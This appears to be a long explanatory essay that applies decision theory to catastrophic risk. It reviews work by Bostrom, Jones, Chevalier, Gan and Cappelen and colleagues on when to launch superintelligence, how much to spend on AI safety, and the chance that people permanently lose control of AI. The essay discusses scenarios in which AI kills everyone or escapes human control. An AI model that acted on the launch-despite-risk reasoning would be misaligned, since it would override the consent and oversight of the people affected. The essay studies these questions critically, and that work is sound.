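The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, so Monton calls it "Nicolausian discounting". He supports it with a version of the St Petersburg game, described by Barrington, in which the prizes are days of life and the game ends after at most 999 tosses. The game's expected value is 999 days, so if expected value is the standard, someone with 1,000 days to live could reasonably stake 999 of them to play. But seven times out of eight, the player would be left with fewer than ten days. Ignoring the tiny chances of enormous prizes avoids the conclusion that this bet is reasonable.

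However, the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. In Barrington's example, two commanders, Boris and Doris, must not kill civilians but may ignore any chance below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's missile would then hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not test it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2%, so she may ignore both and test her missile. By dividing the outcomes further, one could justify ignoring even a very large risk.

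The same thing happens when people divide up actions. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of serious injury. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and crossing once a day for 80 years would give them about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. If each of the 10,000 contributors to the attempt likewise ignored a chance of 1 in 200,000, together they would give up a 5% chance of success.

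Discounting also makes people ignore differences they should care about. Barrington points out that once two risks are both below the threshold, it no longer matters if one is far smaller than the other, or if one would be much worse. A government with a threshold of one in 100,000 would pay nothing to reduce a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to one in a billion.

Another difficulty for discounting small probabilities is that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounters need a procedure for recognising these cases, and that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts they wanted to avoid.

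Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, "tail discounting", which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. Doris can no longer ignore the risk from her missile, because the chance that it kills at least 99 people is 0.4%. But saving one life with a probability just above the threshold would still be at least as good as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a gamble with a probability of 0.000011 can still be better than any sure good, provided the prize is large enough.

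No threshold seems to separate reasonable long shots from unreasonable ones. In practice, it is probably better to reduce probability estimates that have little evidence behind them and to look hard for ways an action could backfire. These steps will rule out most of the bizarre proposals, but they won't resolve the theoretical paradox.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Caution is a more familiar reason for refusing a long shot. Economists, including Weitzman, usually represent it as marginal utility that falls as wealth rises. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this leaves something out, because a person can reasonably care about how bad a gamble's worst outcomes are even when every unit of wealth matters equally to them.

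Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

Buchak's theory allows this by adding a risk function, r, which converts the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into a decision weight. For a gamble with two outcomes,

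value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might have r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of an even chance from 0.5 to 0.25. With this function, Sheila values the risky reserve at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 and chooses the safe one. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of an outcome at least that good.

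The theory does not avoid fanaticism. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so the prize has to be much larger. But some prize will still be large enough unless utility has an upper limit.

It does change the value of protection in a way that may be surprising. The table gives the most a person should pay to lower the probability of losing 1,000 units by 2 percentage points.

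| Change in the probability of catastrophe | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 88% | 20 | 4.4 |
| From 50% to 48% | 20 | 20.4 |
| From 10% to 8% | 20 | 36.4 |

The risk-averse person pays more than the risk-neutral one to reduce the risk when the catastrophe is unlikely, and much less when it is very likely. When the chance of catastrophe is 90%, safety is the unlikely good outcome, and a person who focuses on the worst case gives little weight to making safety slightly more likely. So risk aversion can be a reason against a remedy that is unlikely to work when the catastrophe will probably happen anyway.

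### Pettigrew on preventing extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to donations that aim to secure a long and happy future for humanity. He admits that his figures are speculative.

| Future | Value | Probability without the donation | Change due to the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 in 10 billion |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^13 | about 99.9% | +2 in 10 billion |
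| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 in 10 billion |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 in 10 billion |

The donation slightly raises the chance of the miserable future because people who try to make the future long and happy may succeed only in making it long. It is still worthwhile under expected utility because it adds three times as much to the chance of the best future as to the chance of the worst.

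Pettigrew then uses a risk function of about p^1.5, which roughly describes someone who would take 35 new species for certain over an even chance of 100. The extra weight on the worst future is now more than 300 times the extra weight on the best one. Donating is therefore worse than doing nothing, and donating to a charity that worked towards a painless end to humanity would be better than either.

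Pettigrew also argues that this may hold even for people who are not themselves risk-averse. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to go on, when a fall would badly injure them all. Five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious. Since many people are risk-averse, and many future people probably will be, a donor may have to decide as a risk-averse person would. He presents this as a problem for those who derive their priorities from the size of the future, not as a definitive argument.

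The most doubtful step is the last row of the table. Without the donation, the miserable future accounts for about a billionth of humanity's chance of surviving the century, but Pettigrew gives it a sixth of the extra chance that the donation creates. He defends linking the donation to the miserable future by pointing out that research on dangerous viruses or on AI safety may give bad actors a blueprint. That is a reason to expect some risk of backfire, but hardly one this large for every way of preventing extinction. If the miserable future received less than about 1 in 2,000 of the extra chance, and the best future gained as much as before, the same risk-averse donor should donate.

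Pettigrew discusses other replies. One is that art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give, which would make the best future better than the worst is bad. He accepts that this could reverse the result but finds it a little ad hoc. Another is that people evolved their caution when resources were scarce and might lose some of it over a billion comfortable years. He answers that many cautious people would live in the meantime, and that those who would suffer in the bad future have the strongest claim to consideration.

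The remaining reply is to reject Buchak's theory. Suppose Sheila has a second choice, between seeing another 49 species for certain and visiting a reserve where she will see 100 in exactly the conditions in which she would have seen none at the first risky reserve. If she makes each choice separately, she takes the safe option both times and sees 98, although the two risky reserves together guarantee 100. Pettigrew responds that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will take the second into account when making the first, and will choose both risky reserves. The example also gives a reason not to judge long shots one at a time when they would succeed in different circumstances.

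Buchak herself reached a different conclusion from the same theory in a 2019 lecture. She argued that if we have a fixed sum to spend, morality requires us to put averting extinction first, the health of people alive today second, and improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future third.

### Paying for protection that may fail

Economists had found a similar effect of caution in a more ordinary setting. They call spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection", and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out the standard model, which Ehrlich and Becker introduced in 1972. A person with wealth w spends e on protection and faces a loss of ℓ with probability p(e), which falls as e rises. Their expected utility is

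p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, but not always on self-protection.

Suppose a household has 100 units of wealth and faces a 50% chance of a flood that would destroy 90 of them. It can pay 5 units to lower the chance to 40%.

| Choice | Wealth if there is no flood | Wealth if there is a flood | Chance of flood |
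|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pay | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| Pay | 95 | 5 | 40% |

Paying raises the household's average wealth from 55 to 59, so a risk-neutral household should pay. But the worst of the four outcomes is to pay and be flooded anyway, which leaves the household with half as much as if it had been flooded without paying. If the household's utility is the logarithm of its wealth (a relative risk aversion η of 1), paying lowers its expected utility from 3.45 to 3.38, so the more cautious household does not pay.

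The most a household should pay depends on how much risk will remain. Each row of the next table shows a 10-percentage-point cut in the chance of the same flood.

| Change in the chance of flood | Risk-neutral | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| From 20% to 10% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| From 10% to zero | 9.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 |

The most cautious household pays the most for protection when it removes the danger entirely, because nobody can then pay and still suffer the loss, but pays the least when a large risk remains. Hofmann and Peter, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, find more generally that when people can also save, a more risk-averse person buys more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough.

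Unreliable sea walls have the same problem. A wall is self-insurance as long as it holds, but one that held in only one flood out of five would leave the household with the same 40% chance of losing 90 units as in the first row. A cautious community could reasonably pay a lot for a dependable wall and very little for an unreliable one, or for a curtain that will probably fail.

Changing when people pay can reverse the result. Peter describes a model in which they pay only if the loss does not happen, as with a lawyer who charges only for winning. For the cut from 50% to 40%, the risk-neutral household should then agree to pay up to 15 units, the household with η = 1 up to 32, and the one with η = 2 up to 60. Extinction resembles this case because nobody would be left to need the money. A cautious society might therefore have good reason to refuse an expensive measure with a small chance of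 preventing a flood it would survive, but that reason would have little force if the measure had a small chance of preventing extinction.

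## How much catastrophic risk to accept and how much to spend

How much risk a society should accept and how much it should spend to reduce that risk depend on what mitigation can achieve, as well as on how cautious the society is. Several recent models of advanced AI reach conclusions that seem to differ widely. In one, people alive today may gain on average from launching a superintelligence that will probably kill them. In another, the optimal spending on AI safety is nearly a sixth of national income. Each result depends on an assumption about how effective safety work is, which nobody has measured.

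### Superintelligence as a remedy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats superintelligence as both a source of catastrophe and a remedy for one, whereas most writers on AI risk treat it only as a source. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In the formula for a worthwhile attempt, the catastrophe is the eventual death of everyone now alive, R is close to 1, and the backfire risk h is the chance that the AI kills everybody.

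Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone at once with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

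(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400, and let w0 and w1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. The threshold is then

x < 1 − (w0 × m1) / (w1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. If the launch added only 20 years to life expectancy, without improving the quality of life, the threshold would be 33%.

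The 97% figure shows only that launching at any lower risk would raise average life expectancy. It does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to say so. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but there would be a 24 in 25 chance that everyone would die at once. The figure also depends on giving a year in the thirteenth century of a life the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models discount future years by 3% a year, and at that rate 40 years of life expectancy are worth 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only 33. The threshold then drops from 97% to 44%. The model also compares launching now only with never launching, so it cannot show that launching now is better than launching later.

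### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work lowers the risk by the same fraction g every year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the equivalent continuous rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

At that point, the added safety from waiting a little longer is worth exactly as much as the lives lost in the meantime. If the risk is already lower, the best time to launch is now.

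| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% | Wait if it starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
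| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, which a reader identified as a misprint.)

An early launch is best when safety progress is very fast, because the AI soon becomes safe enough, and usually also when progress is very slow, because waiting hardly reduces the risk. The longest delays come from intermediate-to-slow progress, which is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years to make a difference. If the starting risk is above 97.1%, however, very slow progress no longer favours an early launch. In the model, it is then best to wait a very long time if there is a little progress, and never to launch if there is none. At a 99% risk, for example, launching gives a 1% chance of 1,400 years of life, which is worse than 40 years of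 ordinary life.

The second column uncomfortably implies that people should accept more risk when safety research is going badly. At 1% progress a year, the best choice under the model is to launch an AI even if it has a 69% chance of killing everyone. This follows from the assumption that the only alternative is to die of something else.

The model also takes the rate of progress as known, which amounts to setting the feasibility probability, f, at 1. Suppose instead that safety work is equally likely to lower the risk by 10% a year or to achieve nothing, and that nobody can tell which before the launch. Starting from a risk of 80%, the best wait falls only from the 13.8 years in the table to 12.3, but the average risk at launch rises from 19% to 51%.

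Discounting makes people more willing to delay a launch, because it reduces the value of the very long lives that a launch might bring. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching if there is no safety progress, or to waiting 29 years if progress is 1% a year. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

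In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. He assumes that progress slows at exactly those points, so the result depends largely on the assumed schedule. His advice, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the capability quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully. If the early gains in safety turned out to be small, the case for developing the capability quickly would be much weaker.

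Bostrom also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Developers should then respond to the test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better on average in both scenarios, provided that developers are willing to act on a failed test. Bostrom also points out that a pause can backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers if governments cannot coordinate it.

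### People and values outside the model

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to leaving out the enormous number of people who might live in the future, whom Bostrom had stressed in his earlier work. Häggström also doubts that the model represents people alive today. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch, a subject that Bostrom does not discuss.

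Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. Jan Kulveit wrote that existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or the survival of the world. The commenter habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of a more plausible ethical view, but thinks it useful to work out the implications of one part at a time. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations, and that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier launch, even though concern for children favours a later one.

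This is a good defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery analogy, which the paper presents without any such restriction. A failed operation kills the patient, but it does not kill the patient's children or prevent anyone else from being born. Häggström complains that the restriction is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish alarming conclusions and then say he is not recommending them. But Bostrom states the restriction in the title and the introduction, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

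Arithmetic can partly show how much the omission matters. One reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish population would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The slightly altruistic population would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. By the model's formula, the longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Someone who accepts everything else in the model but cares even a little about future people should therefore reject most of its recommendations to hurry.

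Average life expectancy also doesn't show who receives the extra years. If only 3,000 billionaires got the new medicine, as one commenter imagined, the average would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom discusses distribution mostly in terms of the launch date. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. That argument holds only if these groups get the treatment, and he leaves most questions about who would benefit from AI outside the paper.

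Another reader noticed a footnote that lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model would then approve of killing 97% of people at random so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores distribution, and that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks people may impose on one another.

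Other critics object that the model leaves out the possibility that AI puts people in lasting servitude or misery, which could be worse than death. The model also doesn't put a probability on other ways to live longer, such as better medicine or freezing people's brains until someone can revive them. Bostrom accepts that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

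### What a safer AI is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

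Jones admits that the analogy has limits and that the 4% was not necessarily the right amount. With Hall and Klenow, he had earlier estimated that people would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. The comparison also leaves out whether the spending would work. People had good reason to think staying at home would slow the spread of a virus, but they have no equally dependable way to make a superintelligence safe.

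His next step is simple arithmetic. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. Like the guarantee in Pindyck's calculation, this is the value of removing the risk completely, so Jones adds a function that links spending to risk. In slightly rearranged form, it is

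remaining risk = R × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, ξ is the share of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and z is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the risk before any spending, R, is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP would cut the risk to 0.75%, and spending two years' GDP would cut it to 0.625%, but no amount would bring it below 0.5%.

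In this baseline, Jones finds the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations in which R varies between zero and 2%, φ between zero and 1, and ξ between zero and 0.99. The value of life and the length of the dangerous period vary too.

| Simulations | Average best share of GDP | Runs in which the best share is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% |
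|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count, R up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Modest concern for future people, R up to 2% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Only people now alive count, R up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best share is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

However, the shares in this March 2025 version of the paper look too high given Jones's own value of life. Average consumption is about $56,000, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person around $88,000. In return, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the rest of a typical life at $7.5 million by the end of the decade, so this reduction is worth only about $25,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income.

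If both are in years, each spending share in the ten-year case requires a risk ten times as large as Jones supposes. With φ and ξ at one half, the best share is zero for any risk below about 2.4%, 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Spending nothing would also be best in most of the simulations in the first row of the table. Heavy spending is then justified only if the risk is larger or if we give some weight to future people. Both assumptions are easy to defend. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The modest concern for future people in his second set of simulations triples the value of survival, which lowers the minimum risk that justifies any spending from 2.4% to 0.8%.

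Doubt about feasibility raises the minimum risk that justifies spending. If there is only one chance in five that spending can reduce the risk at all, φ in effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the minimum risk rises from 2.4% to about 12%. So two people who agree about the danger and the value of a life can still reasonably disagree about whether to spend a tenth of GDP or nothing.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Jones's by comparing people's welfare in scenarios from extinction to extreme abundance. It finds that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

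Their result seems to conflict with Bostrom's. One likely reason is that most of the benefits he counts are extra years of life, whereas economic models of AI often emphasise extra consumption, which people value less as they grow richer. In his own earlier work, Jones found that people should accept relatively large risks from AI if it also lowers mortality.

### What people actually pay to prevent extinction

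Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in AI safety but doubts that governments value extinction risk as he assumes. She compares AI to asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere.

She estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that would destroy the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. NASA's asteroid programme, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, has perhaps halved that chance at a cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, the programme lowers the risk to each of 340 million Americans by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

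The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because nearly half of Chevalier's probability comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and she counts them as killing every American. Counting only the asteroids that might end civilisation gives about $1.2 million per life, still far below the usual value.

Low spending is evidence of a low valuation only if more money would have bought more safety at a similar price, as Chevalier assumes. If NASA had already paid for everything useful, a small budget would suggest that the solution was cheap. The public does not seem indifferent either, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on very small risks is adequate. This would be harder still for AI, because experts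 disagree about the probability and there is no equivalent of the successful asteroid test.

Like Frank, she questions whether the loss from extinction equals the sum of the individual deaths, as Jones's baseline assumes, and notes that some philosophers do not regard extinction as bad in itself. Government spending on asteroids is better evidence of how hard it would be to raise Jones's budget than of whether the budget would be worth raising.

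### Choosing before anyone knows what works

In each of Jones's simulations, the planner knows how effective spending will be before choosing how much to spend. Real planners have to commit money before they know this. One method for such choices is minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse its result is than the best option's in the situation that turns out to be real. Planners using this method choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

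Suppose a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units has a 50% chance of happening. If research into preventing it works, a small budget of 20 units would lower the chance to 42%, and a large budget of 60 units would lower it to 35%. If the research does not work, the chance stays at 50%.

| Budget | Expected loss plus cost if research works | Expected loss plus cost if it does not | Largest regret |
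|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 90 |
| Small | 440 | 520 | 30 |
| Large | 410 | 560 | 60 |

The small budget has the lowest maximum regret, so the method selects it without requiring an estimate of the probability that the research will work. Maximising expected value would select the small budget only if that probability were between 25% and 57%, and would otherwise select either no budget or the large one.

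Doing without probabilities is attractive when nobody trusts them, but the method's choice can then depend on an option it rejects. If we add a fourth budget that costs 160 units and would lower the chance of catastrophe to 15% if the research works, its largest regret is 160, so the method rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of the small budget to 130 and that of the large budget to 100, so the method now selects the large budget.

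In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses minimax regret to choose how an AI lab should divide its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers, before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Across the possibilities Gan tests, committing early to constant shares does nearly as well as choosing the best constant shares once the facts are known. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable. Learning about that side effect matters more because the side effect changes what the lab gives up under each allocation.

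In a separate calculation, Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research is already known and uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to advance from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, the lab devotes 50% of its computing power to capability, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger in every later period. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, but AI capabilities are not delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a version that starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

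As Gan says, these probabilities are assumptions about a scenario, not forecasts. The two results are more alike than they look, because in both the plan removes a little under half of the cumulative hazard H, which is the total of the monthly risks. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so when H is very high, removing half of it still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not.

Gan, Jones and Bostrom make very different assumptions about the price of safety.

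| Model | What people give up | Share of the risk that this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, starting at 80% with 10% progress a year | 13.8 years, during which about 29% of people now alive die | 77% |
| Jones, baseline | One year's GDP | 25% |
| Gan, starting at 75% | About two months of one lab's services | 32% |

A year of American GDP is about $29 trillion, far more than the value of two months of any AI lab's services. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, safety is so cheap that Jones's question hardly needs asking, but Gan's plan would achieve almost nothing under Jones's assumptions. None of these figures comes from measuring how much safety research has lowered the risk, so evidence about that would help more in setting the budget than a better estimate of the value of a life.

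The models also differ on who should give up resources for safety. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take computing power from customers than from capability research if customers can use all the computing power freed when that research ends. Otherwise, it is better to slow capability research. One lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that with a share that large, slowing capability research would be better in either case.

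### Safety work that makes failure worse

Safety research that also makes AI more capable could do worse than waste money. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain assumptions safety measures increase the expected harm. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling in the end, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

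1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is likely to reach before its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

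Together, these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present it as a puzzle about which premise to give up. The argument does not apply to safety in general, since sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later.

Such a safety measure postpones the catastrophe but increases the loss, L. The formula for whether an attempt is worthwhile leaves out this increase because it uses the same L with and without the attempt.

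Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, while destruction needs no precision. Even if AI helps with safety, a disaster could happen if the danger briefly gets ahead of it.

The argument can still hold if failure is not certain. Suppose that an early failure would do 100 units of damage, and that safety work would delay the failure until it would do 1,000. Leaving aside any benefits in the meantime, the safety work is worth doing only if it has at least a 90% chance of preventing the later failure altogether. The more damage the later failure would do, the more confident optimists need to be that it can be prevented.

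Another response is to reduce the damage from failures, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, but think it faces the same obstacles as prevention. They add that it could do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. If the damage from a failure doubles every year, a failure that is certain to come in year 5 does 32 units of damage. A failure equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does 130 on average, although the average date is the same. Uncertain timing can therefore increase the expected damage, but they give no particular reason to expect mitigation to make timing less predictable. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful, like handles on the rock face that the climber can grab as she falls.

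The argument's weakest step is its focus on the first failure. Suppose developers would repair the system after the early failure and carry on, and the later failure would happen anyway. The total loss is then 1,100 units without safety work and 1,000 with it. Withholding safety work helps only if the early disaster makes people stop or change course. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that one should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. But they reply that nobody can be certain of a later AI catastrophe, and that a good safety record might bring one forward by attracting investment. Both points are fair, but they show only that the effect of safety work is uncertain, not that it is harmful.

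They also consider the view that the benefits of AI before a final catastrophe outweigh even the catastrophe itself. They regard this as a dangerous gamble because every possible benefit has a matching possible harm. Bostrom's calculation is a more precise version of the same gamble, and it depends just as heavily on the size of the benefits.

The argument is most convincing for work that makes AI reliable enough to sell widely but does little to prevent the worst failures. Before funding such work, a government should ask whether it would lead developers to build more powerful systems sooner, and count any extra danger as backfire risk. The argument does not apply to limits on how powerful AI systems may become, because these would reduce the harm a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of AI research as policies the argument might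 support.

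## Planning as if the goal can be reached

The formula for a worthwhile attempt multiplies the benefit of a remedy by f, the probability that the goal is feasible. Some people think that anyone facing a catastrophe should ignore this doubt and plan as if the goal can be reached. Their argument has three steps:

1. If nobody can prevent the catastrophe, the outcome will be the same whatever people do.
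2. A possibility in which every option has the same outcome cannot affect which option is best.
3. So the best option is the one that would be best if the catastrophe can be prevented.

The argument works when the first premise is true. Suppose a submarine crew has an hour of air left and time to open one of two valves. If the pump still works, the front valve gives them a 60% chance of reaching the surface and the rear valve a 30% chance. If the pump is broken, they will die whichever valve they open. They should open the front valve, and they don't need to know how likely the pump is to work.

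In general, the expected value of an option is

f × (its value if the goal is feasible) + (1 − f) × (its value if the goal is infeasible)

When the second term is the same for every option, it drops out of the comparison. The best choice is then the same for any f above zero, as long as the choice doesn't change f.

f still determines how much the choice matters. If the pump has a 1% chance of working, opening the front valve instead of the rear one raises the crew's chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points. The argument also gives them no reason to believe the pump works.

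### Other uses of the effort, and other harms

The first premise is false if the crew could spend their last hour recording messages to their families. The messages would have value even if the pump were broken, so the crew would have to consider how likely the pump is to work.

Most real catastrophes are like this, because the money and effort put into a full remedy could do some good elsewhere. The table uses the original worked example, in which f is 0.2, and shows what happens if a planner assumes that f is 1.

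| Option | Apparent gain before cost if f is assumed to be 1 | Actual expected gain before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the full remedy, no backfire risk | 100 | 20 |
| Attempt the full remedy, h = 0.03 | 70 | −10 |
| Partial remedy that cuts 3 points | 30 | 30 |

If the two remedies cost the same, the planner would choose the full one, although the partial one is worth more. The full remedy is better only if f is above 0.3, so the planner has to estimate f.

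The second row shows a more dangerous mistake, which is to defend a reckless scheme by saying that there is nothing to lose. A catastrophe that nobody can prevent may still not happen. In the example, it has a 50% chance of not happening even if prevention is impossible, and a scheme that backfires can destroy that chance. Even when the catastrophe is certain, such a scheme can take away the years people would have had before it.

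### One convenient assumption after another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked this way of planning in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022). Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, sums up the post in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a workable plan for making advanced AI safe; the right response is to maximise the log-odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt a mindset of "dying with dignity".

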